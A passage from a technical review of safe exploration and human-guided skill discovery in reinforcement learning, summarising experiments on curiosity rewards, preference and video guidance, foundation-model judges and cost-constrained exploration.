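| Humanoid U-Maze | 0.6 → 200.3 | 130 → 374 | 5.6 → 31.9 |
| Humanoid Loop Pitfall | 14.2 → 493.0 | 121 → 638 | 53.7 → 68.0 |
| Humanoid Big Pitfall | 8.2 → 474.1 | 112 → 647 | 30.8 → 66.7 |

The uncorrected humanoid could often reach its goal but could rarely stay there. Dividing time at goal by coverage gives the average stay in episodes where the robot arrived. On Humanoid Goal, the uncorrected robot stayed about 36 steps and the corrected one about 339. On Humanoid Big Pitfall, the correction raised the average stay from about 27 steps to about 711.

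Coverage fell on five tasks, all with the ant: Ant Goal, the three ant mazes and Ant Big Pitfall. The drop on Ant H-Maze is within the variation among runs, but coverage fell by about ten percentage points on Ant Cross Maze and Ant Big Maze. Li and colleagues argue that the ant did not simply trade coverage for time at goal, because time at goal rose substantially on these tasks. This is a fair reading for an owner who wants the robot to arrive and stay, but an owner who only needs it to arrive, perhaps to deliver a parcel, would get fewer deliveries from the corrected ant in the Cross and Big mazes.

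The corrected agents were also far from safe. On Humanoid Goal, the robot still lasted only 386 of 1,000 steps on average. On Humanoid Loop Pitfall, the robot was better at reaching goals behind it on the right than equivalent goals on the left, because it had explored the right side more, so a successful test on one side would not have been good evidence about the other.

To find out which part of the correction mattered, Li and colleagues tested the parts separately on four tasks, with smaller networks and three runs each. As with time at goal, the $\log Z$ term accounted for most of the improvement:

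| Survival in steps | Car Goal | Humanoid Goal | Ant Big Maze | Ant Hardest Pitfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 465 | 114 | 261 | 381 |
| Weighted loss only | 471 | 146 | 292 | 411 |
| $\log Z$ only | 537 | 397 | 694 | 723 |
| Both | 556 | 413 | 726 | 788 |

In a separate comparison of network depths, corrected agents with 8-layer networks matched or outperformed uncorrected agents with 64-layer networks on every task. The correction increased average training time by only 2.8% in tests that used 64-layer networks for most tasks.

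Li and colleagues also ran a test relevant to agents that keep setting themselves new goals. They ran Point Goal and Car Goal both with a fixed goal and with a new goal after each success. The correction lengthened survival by 5.0% in Point Goal and 2.2% in Car Goal with a fixed goal, and by 13.8% and 18.3% with new goals. A robot that has to keep moving after a success has more opportunities to fail, so ignoring failures during training shortens its survival more.

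Li and colleagues made failure more likely in the walking tasks by reducing the friction of the ground from 1.0 to 0.6. They also weakened the humanoid's joints by cutting the motor settings from 350 to 100 for its torso, from 350 to 200 for its knees and from 100 to 25 for its arms. The corrected and uncorrected agents faced the same conditions, so the comparison between them is fair. But the rate of falling depends on how slippery the researchers made the floor, so none of these figures is an estimate of how often a normal robot would fall.

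### Curious agents that avoid death

Agents that seek surprise may have no explicit goals for anyone to approve, and the early evidence about how they behave around danger dates from 2018. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari video games, without giving them any of the points they scored. The agent's only reward was its own prediction error,

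$$r_t = \lVert f(x_t, a_t) - \phi(x_{t+1}) \rVert_2^2,$$

where $x_t$ is the current screen, $a_t$ is the action, $\phi(x_{t+1})$ is a compressed description of the next screen and $f$ is the agent's prediction of that description. Screens that the agent predicts badly earn it more.

The researchers also removed the signal that marks the end of a game. If that signal cut off all future rewards, an agent with positive rewards would learn to stay alive to keep collecting them. Without the signal, the agent treats dying like any other event and has a reason to avoid it only if what follows is easy to predict.

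The agents avoided dying anyway. Burda and colleagues' explanation is that death sends the player back to the beginning of the game, which the agent has seen many times and can predict well. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. The pattern of remaining bricks grows more complicated during play, but losing the last life restores the original wall, so an agent that stays alive sees less predictable screens. The paper gives no count of deaths to support this account, though the scores are consistent with it. With one way of compressing the screen, the curious agents scored more points than randomly acting agents in 75% of the Atari games.

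Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity works so well partly because game designers arrange new sights to lead players through the task. In games where points have little to do with exploration, a curious agent could do worse than a random one. A home isn't designed this way, so it offers less protection than a game. In Breakout, a curiosity bonus discourages losing a life because that brings back a familiar screen. The same bonus could encourage a robot to smash a vase, because it has rarely seen the pieces.

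### Curious agents that return to danger

Later in 2018, an overlapping team reported almost the opposite behaviour. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, used a different bonus. They fixed one network, $f$, with random settings and trained a second network, $\hat{f}$, to copy its output on the screens that the agent encountered. The bonus for a screen $x$ is the copying error,

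$$i(x) = \lVert \hat{f}(x) - f(x) \rVert_2^2,$$

which tends to be large for screens unlike those in the training data.

This design addresses the "noisy TV" problem, a known weakness of using prediction error as a reward. An agent rewarded for failing to predict the next image may sit in front of a television showing random noise, because it can never learn to predict what comes next. The random network always gives the same output for the same image, so the agent can learn that output even if the world is unpredictable.

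The team's main test was Montezuma's Revenge, a game whose first level has 24 rooms and many deadly obstacles. Agents trained on the bonus alone, without game points, consistently found more than half of the rooms, and 21 in one run. They explored more when the calculation of future bonuses continued after "game over", which made the penalty for dying relatively small. Burda and colleagues justify this choice with the example of a player called Alice, who attempts a difficult manoeuvre to reach a secret room. If she expected no rewards after a failure, she would be too cautious. In practice, she only has to replay the opening, which she already knows.

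Another version of the agent received game points as well as the bonus. Once it had collected all the points it could reliably obtain, it often kept returning to dangerous objects. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates and got on and off disappearing bridges. In a second game, Pitfall!, the researchers saw similar behaviour. They suggest that dangerous situations may keep earning a bonus because they are hard to get into and so remain rare in the agent's experience. A plot of the bonus during one game fits this explanation, as the bonus rose sharply when the agent lost a life or narrowly escaped an enemy. The researchers do not count how often the behaviour occurred or how often it killed the agent.

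The two findings need not conflict. Touching the skull sends the player back to familiar screens, while jumping over it produces rare ones, so an agent could earn the largest bonus by staying close to the skull without touching it. A robot with the same bonus might keep pushing the vase to the edge of the table. The agent can restart the game if it misjudges a jump, but the robot could not undo breaking the vase.

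### Ice next to lava

In *From Curiosity to Competence*, Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025) report death counts, which the earlier papers lack. They built a grid world with walls, ice and lava. Stepping into the lava ends the episode, and an agent on the ice cannot control where it ends up. They compared several sources of reward over 10,000 steps, with five runs for each.

One agent received a reward for information gain, which measures how much the agent expects an action to improve its model of the world. Another received a reward for empowerment, which measures its control over what happens next:

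$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{\omega(a \mid s)} I(S'; A \mid s).$$

Here $I$ is the mutual information between the action $A$ and the next state $S'$, which measures how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the next state. The rule for choosing actions that maximizes it is $\omega$. The agent could move forward, turn left or turn right. If each action leads to a different state with certainty, empowerment is $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits. If the ice makes the probability of each next state the same whichever action the agent takes, empowerment is zero.

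The information-gain agent discovered the most states but often died. It kept returning to the ice to learn to predict its random effects and slipped into the lava. In theory, information gain should fade once an agent knows how random the ice is, but Mantiuk and colleagues found that in practice the agent often confused randomness with something it could still learn. The empowerment agent never died, because it stayed where it started and explored almost nothing.

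An agent that received the sum of both rewards did better than agents that received only one. It explored most of the world and avoided the ice once it learned that it had little control there, so it discovered more states per death. In a second experiment, the agents learned their own representation of the world from images over a million steps. The combined reward again had some advantage, but a smaller one.

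This result suggests an easy way to make exploration safer, although Mantiuk and colleagues acknowledge that simple grids leave out the difficulties of open-ended worlds. Empowerment also protects only the agent's own control. It kept the agent out of the lava because dying ended that control, but it would do little to stop a robot from smashing a vase, since the robot could still move around the room much as before.

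*Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a driving system that uses prediction error as a warning rather than as a curiosity reward. A larger error lowers the threshold for a safety intervention, so the system is more likely to step in when the situation is unfamiliar.

### Harm as a labelled region

Simulation is good at isolating causes. Li and colleagues changed the learning rule but kept the robot, the floor and the hazards the same, so the improvement in survival is strong evidence that the missing survival mass contributed to the falls. Mantiuk and colleagues likewise put agents with different rewards on the same map. The explanation for the skull-jumping agent is less certain, because nobody tested what happens when dangerous screens are common in its training data.

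The frequency of harm is much harder to generalize to the real world. In Cliff Walking, the designer chose to make 10 of the 48 cells hazards. Mantiuk and colleagues placed lava beside the narrow exit from the starting area, so any agent had to pass it to explore. A different layout would have changed the number of deaths even if the agents had learned in the same way. Nobody has a comparable map of everything a robot could damage in a flat.

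The experiments also leave untested what agents do after they reach goals they chose themselves. Åström and colleagues let agents choose their own goals, but the agents acted in small worlds and stopped on arrival. Li and colleagues studied more complicated robots and what happened after arrival, but they assigned the goals. NSC's *Environment-Agnostic Autotelic Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a project summary from a Swedish supercomputing centre, describes a plan by the Lund group behind the first study to combine self-chosen goals with contrastive reinforcement learning. The summary reports no results, and the project aims for stable learning and broader skills rather than safety.

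Even a combined experiment would record only the harm its designers had defined. In Li and colleagues' tasks, most obstacles are "ghost" objects that robots pass through, and a failure means entering a region the researchers marked in advance. The maze walls are solid, but touching one does not count as a failure. An ant that reaches its goal too fast and crashes into a wall therefore has no recorded failures unless it falls over.

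## Trials of human guidance on goals and skills

Designers marked every hazard in those simulations before training began. Several research groups have instead tried to guide an agent with human judgement, given before or during training. Most of their trials concern skill discovery, in which each behaviour has its own label $z$.

### Why skill discovery favours large changes

Early methods maximise the mutual information between states and labels, $I(S;Z)$, which measures how much an observer can tell about the label from the states. Park and colleagues point out that this quantity does not depend on the distance between states. It stays the same if every state $s$ is replaced with $f(s)$, for any invertible function $f$. Many early skills therefore involved very little movement.

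Their general remedy, distance-maximising skill discovery, uses a learned map $\phi$ from states to vectors with as many dimensions as the label. The reward for a step from $s$ to $s'$ is

$$r = (\phi(s') - \phi(s))^{\top} z, \quad \text{subject to } \lVert \phi(x) - \phi(y) \rVert \leq d(x,y) \text{ for all states } x, y.$$

The agent receives more reward for a step the further that step moves it in the direction of its label. Over an episode the intermediate terms cancel, leaving $(\phi(s_T) - \phi(s_0))^{\top} z$, so the total reward depends only on the first and last states. Under the constraint, two states can be no further apart in the map $\phi$ than the distance function $d$ allows. The agent learns to finish as far from its starting state as it can, in a different direction for each label.

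The distance function $d$ determines which changes count as large. The LSD method uses the straight-line distance between states. On a corridor, a skill that takes the robot from position 0 to position 5 earns a reward of up to 5, whether or not the robot crosses a hazard at position 3. Park and colleagues instead use $-\log q(s' \mid s)$, where $q$ estimates how likely the agent's current skills are to produce the step from $s$ to $s'$. In a simulated task with a robot arm and an object, LSD moved mainly the gripper, while Park and colleagues' method also learned to push the object. Under their measure, smashing a vase would count as a long distance at first, because the agent rarely does it. The reward would fall with practice, and the agent would move on to something harder.

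METRA, a method that two of the trials below build on, measures the distance between two states by the smallest number of steps between them. If the robot can smash the vase in one step, that step earns no more reward than any other. The vase can't be restored, but this doesn't increase the reward, because METRA's distance constraint applies in both directions and the shorter distance sets the limit. METRA therefore neither specially rewards breaking things nor discourages it.

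A designer can restrict $\phi$ to selected features, such as the robot's position. Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana object in *Controlled Diversity with Preference* (2023) that an agent can still learn undesirable skills while varying only those features. They propose asking a person which parts of the environment are suitable for learning.

### Restricting skills to a preferred region

In their method, controlled diversity, the person compares two short segments of the agent's behaviour and picks the better one. A network $\hat{r}$ learns to score individual states so that the scores explain the choices. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, the probability that the person prefers segment $\sigma^1$ to $\sigma^2$ is

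$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(s_t^1)}{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(s_t^1) + \exp \sum_t \hat{r}(s_t^2)}.$$

If the segments' total scores are 2 and 1, the model expects the person to choose the first about 73% of the time.

The algorithm then rescales the scores to between 0 and 1 and keeps the states that score at least $\beta$. It divides this preferred region among the skills, giving each label a different part, and trains the agent to reach those parts. While exploring, the agent also receives more reward for states with high scores and for states it has seldom visited.

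Hussonnois and colleagues tested the method in a simulated square room where the preferred area was the top right corner. With full knowledge of the room and the true preferences, all the skills went to that corner, while an unguided version spread them evenly. In a harder test without this knowledge, the guided agent still spent more time in preferred states than two other exploration methods, one of which used the same kind of learned preference score. The half cheetah learned to run backwards, as preferred, at various speeds, but only after the researchers compared states using features from the preference network. The speeds varied most with the threshold $\beta$ at 0.5. Lower thresholds produced skills that covered short distances, and higher ones made the skills too similar.

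Neither test contained a hazard, so the tests show that preferences can direct skills towards a place, but not that they make the skills safer. In the last stage of the design, the agent's reward is $\log q(s \mid z)$, which depends on how typical a state is of the region assigned to the skill. This reward leaves out the preference score, so nothing discourages the agent from crossing a bad area on the way to a good one.

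In 2025, Hussonnois and colleagues tested controlled diversity in a circular room with four hazardous areas. The method found a varied set of safe destinations, but the agent took harmful routes to some of them.

### Scoring the whole behaviour

Their replacement, human-aligned skill discovery, adds the preference score to the reward for every step:

$$r = \alpha\, \hat{r}(s,a) + (\phi(s') - \phi(s))^{\top} z.$$

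The score now depends on the action as well as the state, and it affects the whole path. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much variety the agent gives up to satisfy the person.

In the circular room, a simulated person preferred paths that went far from the centre and avoided the hazards. Hussonnois and colleagues trained each method five times and sampled 2,000 skills. LSD, which had no guidance, covered the whole room, including the hazards, while the guided skills covered most of the safe area and went round the hazards. A second version takes $\alpha$ as an input, so one trained agent can act on different weights. With $\alpha$ at 0, its skills looked like LSD's. As $\alpha$ rose through 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 to 1, the skills followed the preferences more closely and covered less of the room.

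The researchers also checked whether the skills stayed safe in use. They trained a controller to choose among the skills and reach random goals, without telling it where the hazards were. The figures are averages over nine runs and 1,000 goals, and the cost comes from entering hazardous areas:

| Method | Guidance during skill learning | Goals reached | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAYN (the discriminator method) | none | 23.9% | 23.9 |
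| LSD | none | 99.5% | 12.0 |
| Human-aligned skill discovery | preferences | 98.5% | 6.7 |
| SMERL | true reward | 75.6% | 9.5 |
| SMERL with preferences | preferences | 68.9% | 3.9 |

Guidance reduced the cost by 44% compared with LSD, and the agent reached almost as many goals. SMERL, which first learns to earn a high reward and then learns varied ways to do so, had the lowest cost when trained on preferences, but it missed nearly a third of the goals. An owner with something fragile in the room might still choose it. The guided skills were far from harmless, because a controller that has no information about the hazards can combine safe skills into an unsafe path.

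Results with more realistic robots were mixed. The researchers trained five simulated robots in a square room with four hazards, again with five runs each. For a simple point robot and a racing car, guidance gave a better balance of coverage and safety than LSD. For an ordinary car and two four-legged robots, LSD did little that was unsafe because it failed to learn useful movement, which makes it a poor baseline for safety. The guided agents for these three robots relied almost entirely on the preference score.

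In another room, the simulated person wanted the robot to push a box as far as possible. With every robot, guided agents moved the box over more of the room than LSD did. The method thus produces whatever behaviour the preferences favour, even when that behaviour disturbs the room more.

### Videos of what to do and what not to do

Comparisons during training take up a person's time, so Kim and colleagues collect the guidance in advance. Their method, DoDont, usually starts with four videos of desirable behaviour and four of undesirable behaviour. A classifier $\hat{p}$ learns to tell from two successive frames which kind of video they came from. Its output then multiplies METRA's reward:

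$$r = \hat{p}(s,s')\,(\phi(s') - \phi(s))^{\top} z.$$

A step that resembles the good videos keeps its reward, and one that resembles the bad videos loses most of it.

Kim and colleagues ran each experiment four times. On a simulated four-legged robot, unguided METRA moved mainly by rolling. Given videos of running as good examples and random movement as bad ones, DoDont learned to run upright, including in directions the videos did not show. In another test, with rolling and flipping as the bad examples, it learned to run while avoiding both. The bad examples were necessary because a version that only encouraged the good ones did not capture the intended behaviour.

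In another experiment, the left side of an open plane counted as hazardous and the right side as safe. METRA spread over both sides, while DoDont stayed mostly on the right. A hand-written reward did even better, because "right of the centre line" is easy to code. Flipping was harder to describe. On the half cheetah, a hand-written reward for running with a penalty for flipping failed, apparently because running sometimes tilts the body enough to trigger the penalty.

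Multiplying the reward by the classifier's output worked better here than adding the output to it, which is how human-aligned skill discovery uses its score. But multiplication limits how strongly the guidance can discourage a step, because it can only cancel what the step would have earned. Suppose each step of progress earns 1, a forbidden patch two steps wide lies across the path, and going round it takes six extra steps. With a multiplier of 0 on the patch, the robot loses 2 units of reward by crossing and 6 by going round, so it crosses. If 4 were subtracted for each forbidden step instead, it would lose 8 by crossing and would go round. This problem could not appear on the plane, because there was no safe ground beyond the hazard.

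### Labels for kinds of behaviour

Choosing the better of two segments becomes inefficient when a person wants several kinds of skill. If both running and jumping are welcome, comparing them provides little information. In *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, a 2026 paper by the team behind the two preference methods, the person instead labels single segments, either assigning each to a category such as "running" or marking it irrelevant.

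The paper compares the two kinds of question mathematically. Let $p$ be the probability that a random segment is irrelevant, and let $|C|$ be the number of categories, counting "irrelevant" as one. A label says something about a relevant category with probability $1-p$. A comparison helps with a chosen category only if one segment belongs to it and the other does not, which has probability

$$\frac{1-p}{|C|-1}\left(1 - \frac{1-p}{|C|-1}\right).$$

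If half of all segments are irrelevant, a label is informative 50% of the time. A comparison is informative 11% of the time with four relevant categories and 3% with sixteen.

The labels train a predictor, and each skill is assigned to one category and gets more reward when the predictor places it in that category. In a two-dimensional room with 2 to 16 target sectors, skills learned from comparisons began to miss sectors once there were four, while skills learned from labels covered the sectors more evenly. On four simulated walking robots, with five runs each and 1,400 labels, the method generally beat five alternatives after further training on specific tasks. Even with 40 labels, it produced better skills than a similar method with no feedback.

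All of these measures concern relevance. The relevant categories were the tasks in a standard benchmark, so the half cheetah learned to run forwards and do backflips. In the DoDont trials, however, flipping was one of the behaviours to avoid because it could damage the robot. A category system could be used for safety, but lying still and breaking the furniture would both count as "irrelevant", so the agent would have no reason to avoid one more than the other.

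### Language and vision models as judges

*Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* (Yang, Moerland and colleagues, 2025) replaces the person's comparisons or videos with a written request to a general-purpose model. Its method, FoG, multiplies METRA's reward by a score, which is 1 for acceptable states and, in the main experiments, 0 for the rest.

When the agent receives measurements such as joint angles, a language model (ChatGPT or Claude) writes the scoring function as code. When asked to prevent the half cheetah from flipping, the model chose to limit the angle of the front of the body to 1.57 radians (90 degrees). A supervisor can read and correct such a rule before training starts. When the agent receives only images, CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, compares each image with two descriptions, such as "agent stands normally" and "agent flips over". The state scores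 1 if the image is closer to the first description.

Yang and colleagues trained each agent three times. In the image version of the half cheetah, the robot flipped in more than 70% of episodes with METRA and more than 35% with DoDont. FoG had the lowest rate of flips among the methods that learned to move widely. Three other methods rarely flipped because they hardly moved. When the researchers randomly reversed more of the scores from CLIP, which acted as the judge, the robot flipped more often but covered nearly as much ground, so a supervisor who watched only its coverage might not notice the errors in the scores.

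FoG was tested for safety as well as usefulness, but the safety tests were narrow. In the image tests with hazardous areas, the descriptions were "ground is blue" and "ground is orange", because colour was the only sign of position. CLIP recognised the colour, but a person had already decided which colour was dangerous. The flipping tests worked the same way. These tests show that a model can recognise a hazard someone has named, but not that it can decide for itself which goals are acceptable.

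The other tests were about style. When the researchers asked for a "twisted" humanoid, ten people who watched videos judged FoG's humanoid more twisted 90% of the time. For a humanoid held upright by a string, people judged FoG's posture more like running 70% of the time.

Yang and colleagues also describe an earlier method in which a language model describes each state, and the agent is rewarded for reaching states with different descriptions. This favours variety that people would notice. It could also reward the agent for breaking a vase, since the model would describe a broken vase differently from a whole one.

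Like any method that scores single states, FoG may miss problems in how an agent reaches its goal. For example, a picture of a robot beside an intact vase doesn't show that its arm is swinging towards the vase. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest scoring sequences instead.

### Where the human judgement came from

Very little of this guidance came from people. In both preference methods and in the labelling method, a reward function that the researchers had written answered the agent's questions in the main experiments. This makes tests cheap and repeatable, but it assumes a consistent judge who already has a formula for what is good. In the circular room, that formula was

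$$\lVert x_t - x_0 \rVert + \lVert x_t - x_{t-1} \rVert - \mathbb{1}[x_t \text{ is in a hazardous area}],$$

where $x_t$ is the robot's position. The simulated person would accept a hazard in exchange for enough distance, and a real owner might not.

For the walking tests, Kim and colleagues made the good videos by training agents on the true task reward for more than 2 million steps and recording the results. The bad videos came mostly from random behaviour in an existing dataset. The researchers did not film people or ask them for opinions. For a new robot with no reward function, somebody would have to produce the good examples another way. The researchers acknowledge that videos of the robot in its own environment are not readily available in practice.

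The trials that used human judgements were small. Hussonnois and colleagues spent about an hour giving 1,400 judgements for the circular room. They trained a preference model on these judgements, then used it to answer the agent's questions during the agent's training. The resulting skills were about as good as those from the formula, though the process was noisier. For the labelling method, the researchers themselves supplied 400 labels during training, in 12 sessions of about a minute and a half each, and the skills again looked similar.

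In that second trial, the human labels differed from the simulated ones 30% of the time, partly because the formula rejected paths that ended just outside a target sector, while people often accepted them. The disagreement did little harm when the task was to head roughly north. For a hazard, however, borderline cases matter most, and a person who accepts near misses could teach the robot to pass too close. In separate tests with simulated mistakes, getting 10% of the labels wrong had little effect, but getting more than 50% wrong substantially weakened the skills before further training.

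The people who trained these agents were all researchers who knew the task, and they judged pictures of a dot's path across a room. The trials didn't test whether people would notice a small side effect in a video, such as a cracked vase in the corner.

### What the judge has not seen

Feedback can only cover behaviour that somebody has shown or thought of. With just 40 comparisons, human-aligned skill discovery followed the preferences about as poorly as LSD. More comparisons help with the hazards they include, but if none of them shows a vase, the preference network's score for a broken vase is a guess. Skill discovery makes this worse because it rewards the agent for moving far from its starting point, towards states the network has not learned about.

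Yang and colleagues found an example in DoDont. On images of the half cheetah, its classifier had learned to use the colour of the ground instead of the robot's posture, and it gave high scores to bad behaviour that the videos didn't show. The comparison is somewhat harsh, since Kim and colleagues had foreseen this shortcut. In their own flipping tests, they gave the classifier images with a plain floor and gave the agent direct measurements of its body. But a home has many such misleading cues, and nobody could remove them all.

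Hussonnois and colleagues argue that feedback during training can deal with dangers that a constraint written in advance would miss. Their own settings limit that advantage, because feedback stops early and the person never sees skills that appear later. In the circular room, the agent trains without guidance for 30,000 steps and then receives ten rounds of feedback, 12,000 steps apart. The last round comes at around step 140,000 of a million, and the preference network stays fixed for the remaining 86% of training. In the more realistic rooms, feedback stops at around step 600,000 of 5 or 10 million.

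Another weakness of the labelling method is that the person may never see a dangerous behaviour if the predictor wrongly classifies it as irrelevant. The method discards segments classified this way to save the person's time. This is sensible when the aim is relevance, since without it only 2% of the labels on one robot concerned a relevant behaviour.

Feedback during training also does little to prevent harm from exploration. The robot must break the vase, or come close, before a person can see that it might break it. Videos and written descriptions avoid this problem if someone can supply them without using the robot. *COLLIE* (2026) claims to guide skill discovery with a few human labels while avoiding hazardous exploration.

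Finally, the guidance can be reversed. In human-aligned skill discovery, the preference score is multiplied by $\alpha$. If a step into a hazard has a score of −1, it lowers the robot's reward by 0.2 when $\alpha = 0.2$ and raises it by 0.2 when $\alpha = -0.2$. Hussonnois and colleagues report, without giving figures, that a negative $\alpha$ can lead the agent to discover skills contrary to human values, and they recommend that future applications keep it positive. Someone could also reverse DoDont by swapping its good and bad videos, or FoG by swapping its two descriptions, and the training would run as before.

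Feedback about what people object to can therefore also be used to train an agent to do those things. The version of human-aligned skill discovery that takes $\alpha$ as an input offers some protection, because it did not work reliably when $\alpha$ was outside its training range of 0 to 1. Reversing the preferences would probably require retraining the agent, but not collecting new feedback. An operator can set $\alpha$ to 0 without doing either, and the preferences then have no effect on the agent's skills.

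## Trials of safety constraints on exploration

The preferences, videos and descriptions in those trials changed what the agent was rewarded for. Another approach leaves the agent's goals unchecked and limits what it may do while pursuing them. The limit usually depends on a cost signal, a number separate from the reward that the agent receives when it has done something unsafe. The agent may explore freely as long as its total cost per episode stays below a threshold.

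Unlike the side-effect penalties described earlier, which reduce the agent's reward, a cost limit is separate from the reward. In the six-state example, a robot whose goal was a broken vase would accept the penalty whenever the penalty's weight was below 2. A strict cost limit applies however much reward the goal offers. Because someone assigns the costs to particular events, the limit can forbid breaking the vase and still allow cooking the egg.

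### A guarantee and its conditions

Huang and colleagues prove that an agent can explore without a reward and, with high probability, stay within a cost limit in every episode, while using hardly more data than an unrestricted agent. In their model, the total cost of an episode lies between 0 and 1, and a policy is safe if its expected total cost is at most a limit $\tau$. As in the reward-free framework described earlier, the agent explores first and plans for a reward function afterwards, but here the cost limit for planning may differ from the one for exploration.

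The theorem has three main conditions:

- The agent knows the cost function from the start, so it does not have to discover a cost by incurring it.
- It starts with a baseline policy whose expected cost is below the limit by at least some known amount $\kappa$.
- For every limit that applies, some policy has an expected cost clearly below it. The gap between the limit and the lowest achievable cost is the safety margin, $\Delta$.

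Huang and colleagues argue that an agent without this kind of prior information will inevitably violate the limit, because it knows too little about the environment at first.

Their algorithm keeps an estimated model of the environment. For each policy $\pi$, it also computes an upper bound $U(\pi)$ on the error in any value calculated from that model. At first the agent runs only the baseline. Once the model predicts the baseline's cost accurately enough, the agent may run any policy that satisfies

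$$\hat{V}_c^{\pi} + U(\pi) \leq \tau,$$

where $\hat{V}_c^{\pi}$ is the policy's estimated cost. Among these policies, the algorithm picks the one with the largest $U$. The new data reduce the uncertainty, which allows more policies, and exploration ends when no permitted policy has much uncertainty left.

The agent can still learn about forbidden policies, some of which a later cost limit could allow. The proof uses a mixture in which the agent follows a forbidden policy in a small share of episodes and the baseline in the rest, so its average cost could still be below the limit. The algorithm is therefore allowed to explore as this mixture would, and once it has little uncertainty about the mixture, it can't have much about the forbidden policy.

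By the same argument, a policy can count as "safe" and still do a lot of harm. Suppose that breaking a vase has a cost of 1 and the limit on average cost per episode is 0.01. A policy that breaks a vase in one episode out of a hundred satisfies the limit, so the agent could break about 100 vases over 10,000 episodes. The limit cannot be zero, because no policy could then have a cost below it.

The claim about data also depends on the margin. Without a cost limit, the algorithm needs a number of episodes proportional to $HS^2A/\epsilon^2$, ignoring logarithmic terms, where $H$ is the length of an episode, $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $\epsilon$ is the permitted error. With a limit during exploration only, the bound becomes

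$$\frac{HS^2A}{\Delta^2}\left(\frac{1}{\epsilon^2} + \frac{1}{\kappa^2}\right).$$

The safety constraint does not change how the bound grows with the number of states and actions. But $\Delta$ cannot exceed $\tau$, so with a limit of 0.01 the factor $1/\Delta^2$ is at least 10,000. Because this is an upper bound, an agent may need less data in practice, but the theorem does not show that learning under strict limits takes little data.

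### Taking over before a failure

*Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert, 2025) combines a goal-conditioned policy with a separate safety policy. The safety policy trains first, in a simulator that can start the system in any situation, and learns to bring it back to a stable state. This policy takes no goal as input, because the researchers assume that keeping balance works the same way everywhere. The untrained goal-conditioned policy then begins exploring, and the safety policy takes over when recovery becomes doubtful.

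To judge this, the algorithm estimates how long a recovery would take. The safety policy receives a reward of 1 for every step it spends in a set of stable states. If it reaches them after $T$ steps and stays, its total reward, discounted by $\gamma$ per step, is $\gamma^T/(1-\gamma)$, so the algorithm can calculate $T$ from the total. The critic predicts a distribution of outcomes, and the algorithm uses the average of the worst 10%.

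Estimated recovery time alone is unreliable near states from which the agent cannot recover. The true recovery time jumps from a finite number to infinity there, but a neural network smooths out the jump, so some unrecoverable states look recoverable. The researchers therefore add a signal $h(s)$ that rises continuously from −1 in the middle of the permitted range to 0 at its edge. If the predicted worst value of $h$ is above −0.1, the algorithm assigns the state the maximum risk.

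The method was tested in two simulated systems. In one, a cart had to carry an upright pole to positions on a track. In the other, a drone had to fly to points inside a box. Leaving the track or the box, or tilting too far, counted as a mistake and ended the episode. Both systems are unstable, so an agent that acts at random or does nothing soon makes a mistake.

The cart trained for 500,000 steps in each of 12 runs and the drone for a million steps in each of 9. The worst cart run had 27 mistakes and the worst drone run had 7, while some runs had none. A standard agent with hindsight relabelling made many more. The figures of 27 and 7 come from the safest variant for each system and exclude any mistakes made during the safety policy's own training. The variant the researchers recommend as a default for both systems made up to 10 mistakes with the drone.

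With the cart, the standard agent reached about 98% of its goals. The protected agent reached 70%, because the safety policy kept the cart away from some goals near the ends of the track. With the drone, the two agents reached almost the same share of goals, although the protected agent's results varied more.

All the mistakes with the cart happened after the safety policy had taken over, so the switch came too late. Performance depended heavily on the earlier training. One of the four safety policies for the cart led to no mistakes in any of its three runs, while the worst led to more than 25. In a typical failure, the safety critics disagreed sharply beforehand, so the researchers suggest using that disagreement as another warning.

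The thresholds for switching also mattered. In the main cart tests, the safety policy took control when the estimated recovery time exceeded 70 steps and gave it back when the time fell below 30. Using 30 for both eliminated mistakes, but the cart could then reach few goals. The drone was safest with equal thresholds, so an engineer would have to tune them again for each robot.

Every goal in these tests was within the permitted range, so no goal was itself a mistake. The results therefore concern harm from exploration and from the routes agents take to their goals. The assumption that safety works the same way everywhere is better suited to keeping balance than to protecting a vase. A robot can fall over anywhere in a flat, but it can break the vase only where the vase stands, so a safety policy would need the vase's position as an input.

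### Learning from failures somewhere else

The safety policy can learn from failures in a simulator before it has to prevent them. *Learning to be Safe* (2020) explains that this order is useful because an agent has to visit unsafe states to learn what is unsafe. It suggests gathering that experience where failures matter less, such as in simulation, with a person present, or with the robot moving slowly, or taking it from records of past accidents.

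In *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023) first train a policy to explore safely without a task. This policy, the guide, learns in a controlled environment where it may exceed the cost limit. It receives a reward for the distance it moves at each step and learns to keep its costs below the limit. Once the task is known, a second policy, the student, learns it in an environment where violations are no longer allowed. The student receives extra reward for actions the guide would be likely to take, and this reward has less weight as the student becomes safer.

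The researchers prove that a guide that is safe in the controlled environment is also safe in the real one if the two environments offer the same actions, the real limit is no stricter, and nothing that the guide cannot observe affects the costs. The last condition is hard to meet in a home, where a guide that cannot detect vases would satisfy it only if breaking them added no cost.

The tests used Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks. A robot had to reach a target without entering hazardous areas or hitting obstacles, and two of the three layouts contained vases. Each step with an unsafe interaction added a cost of 1. Over 10 runs per layout, the best version of the method kept the average cost within the limit throughout the student's training. Agents that learned from scratch exceeded the limit early on, and starting an agent from a safe policy and then training it on the new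 task did not solve the problem. The only other method that stayed safe throughout relied on an expert that already knew the task.

In the best version, the student acts until it incurs a cost, and then the guide takes control for the rest of the episode. This can prevent repeated damage, but the guide would step in only after the student had broken the first vase. This still counts as safe because the limit applies to the whole episode and allows a few unsafe actions. Another version gradually handed control from the guide to the student, but it did not stay safe in the two harder layouts.

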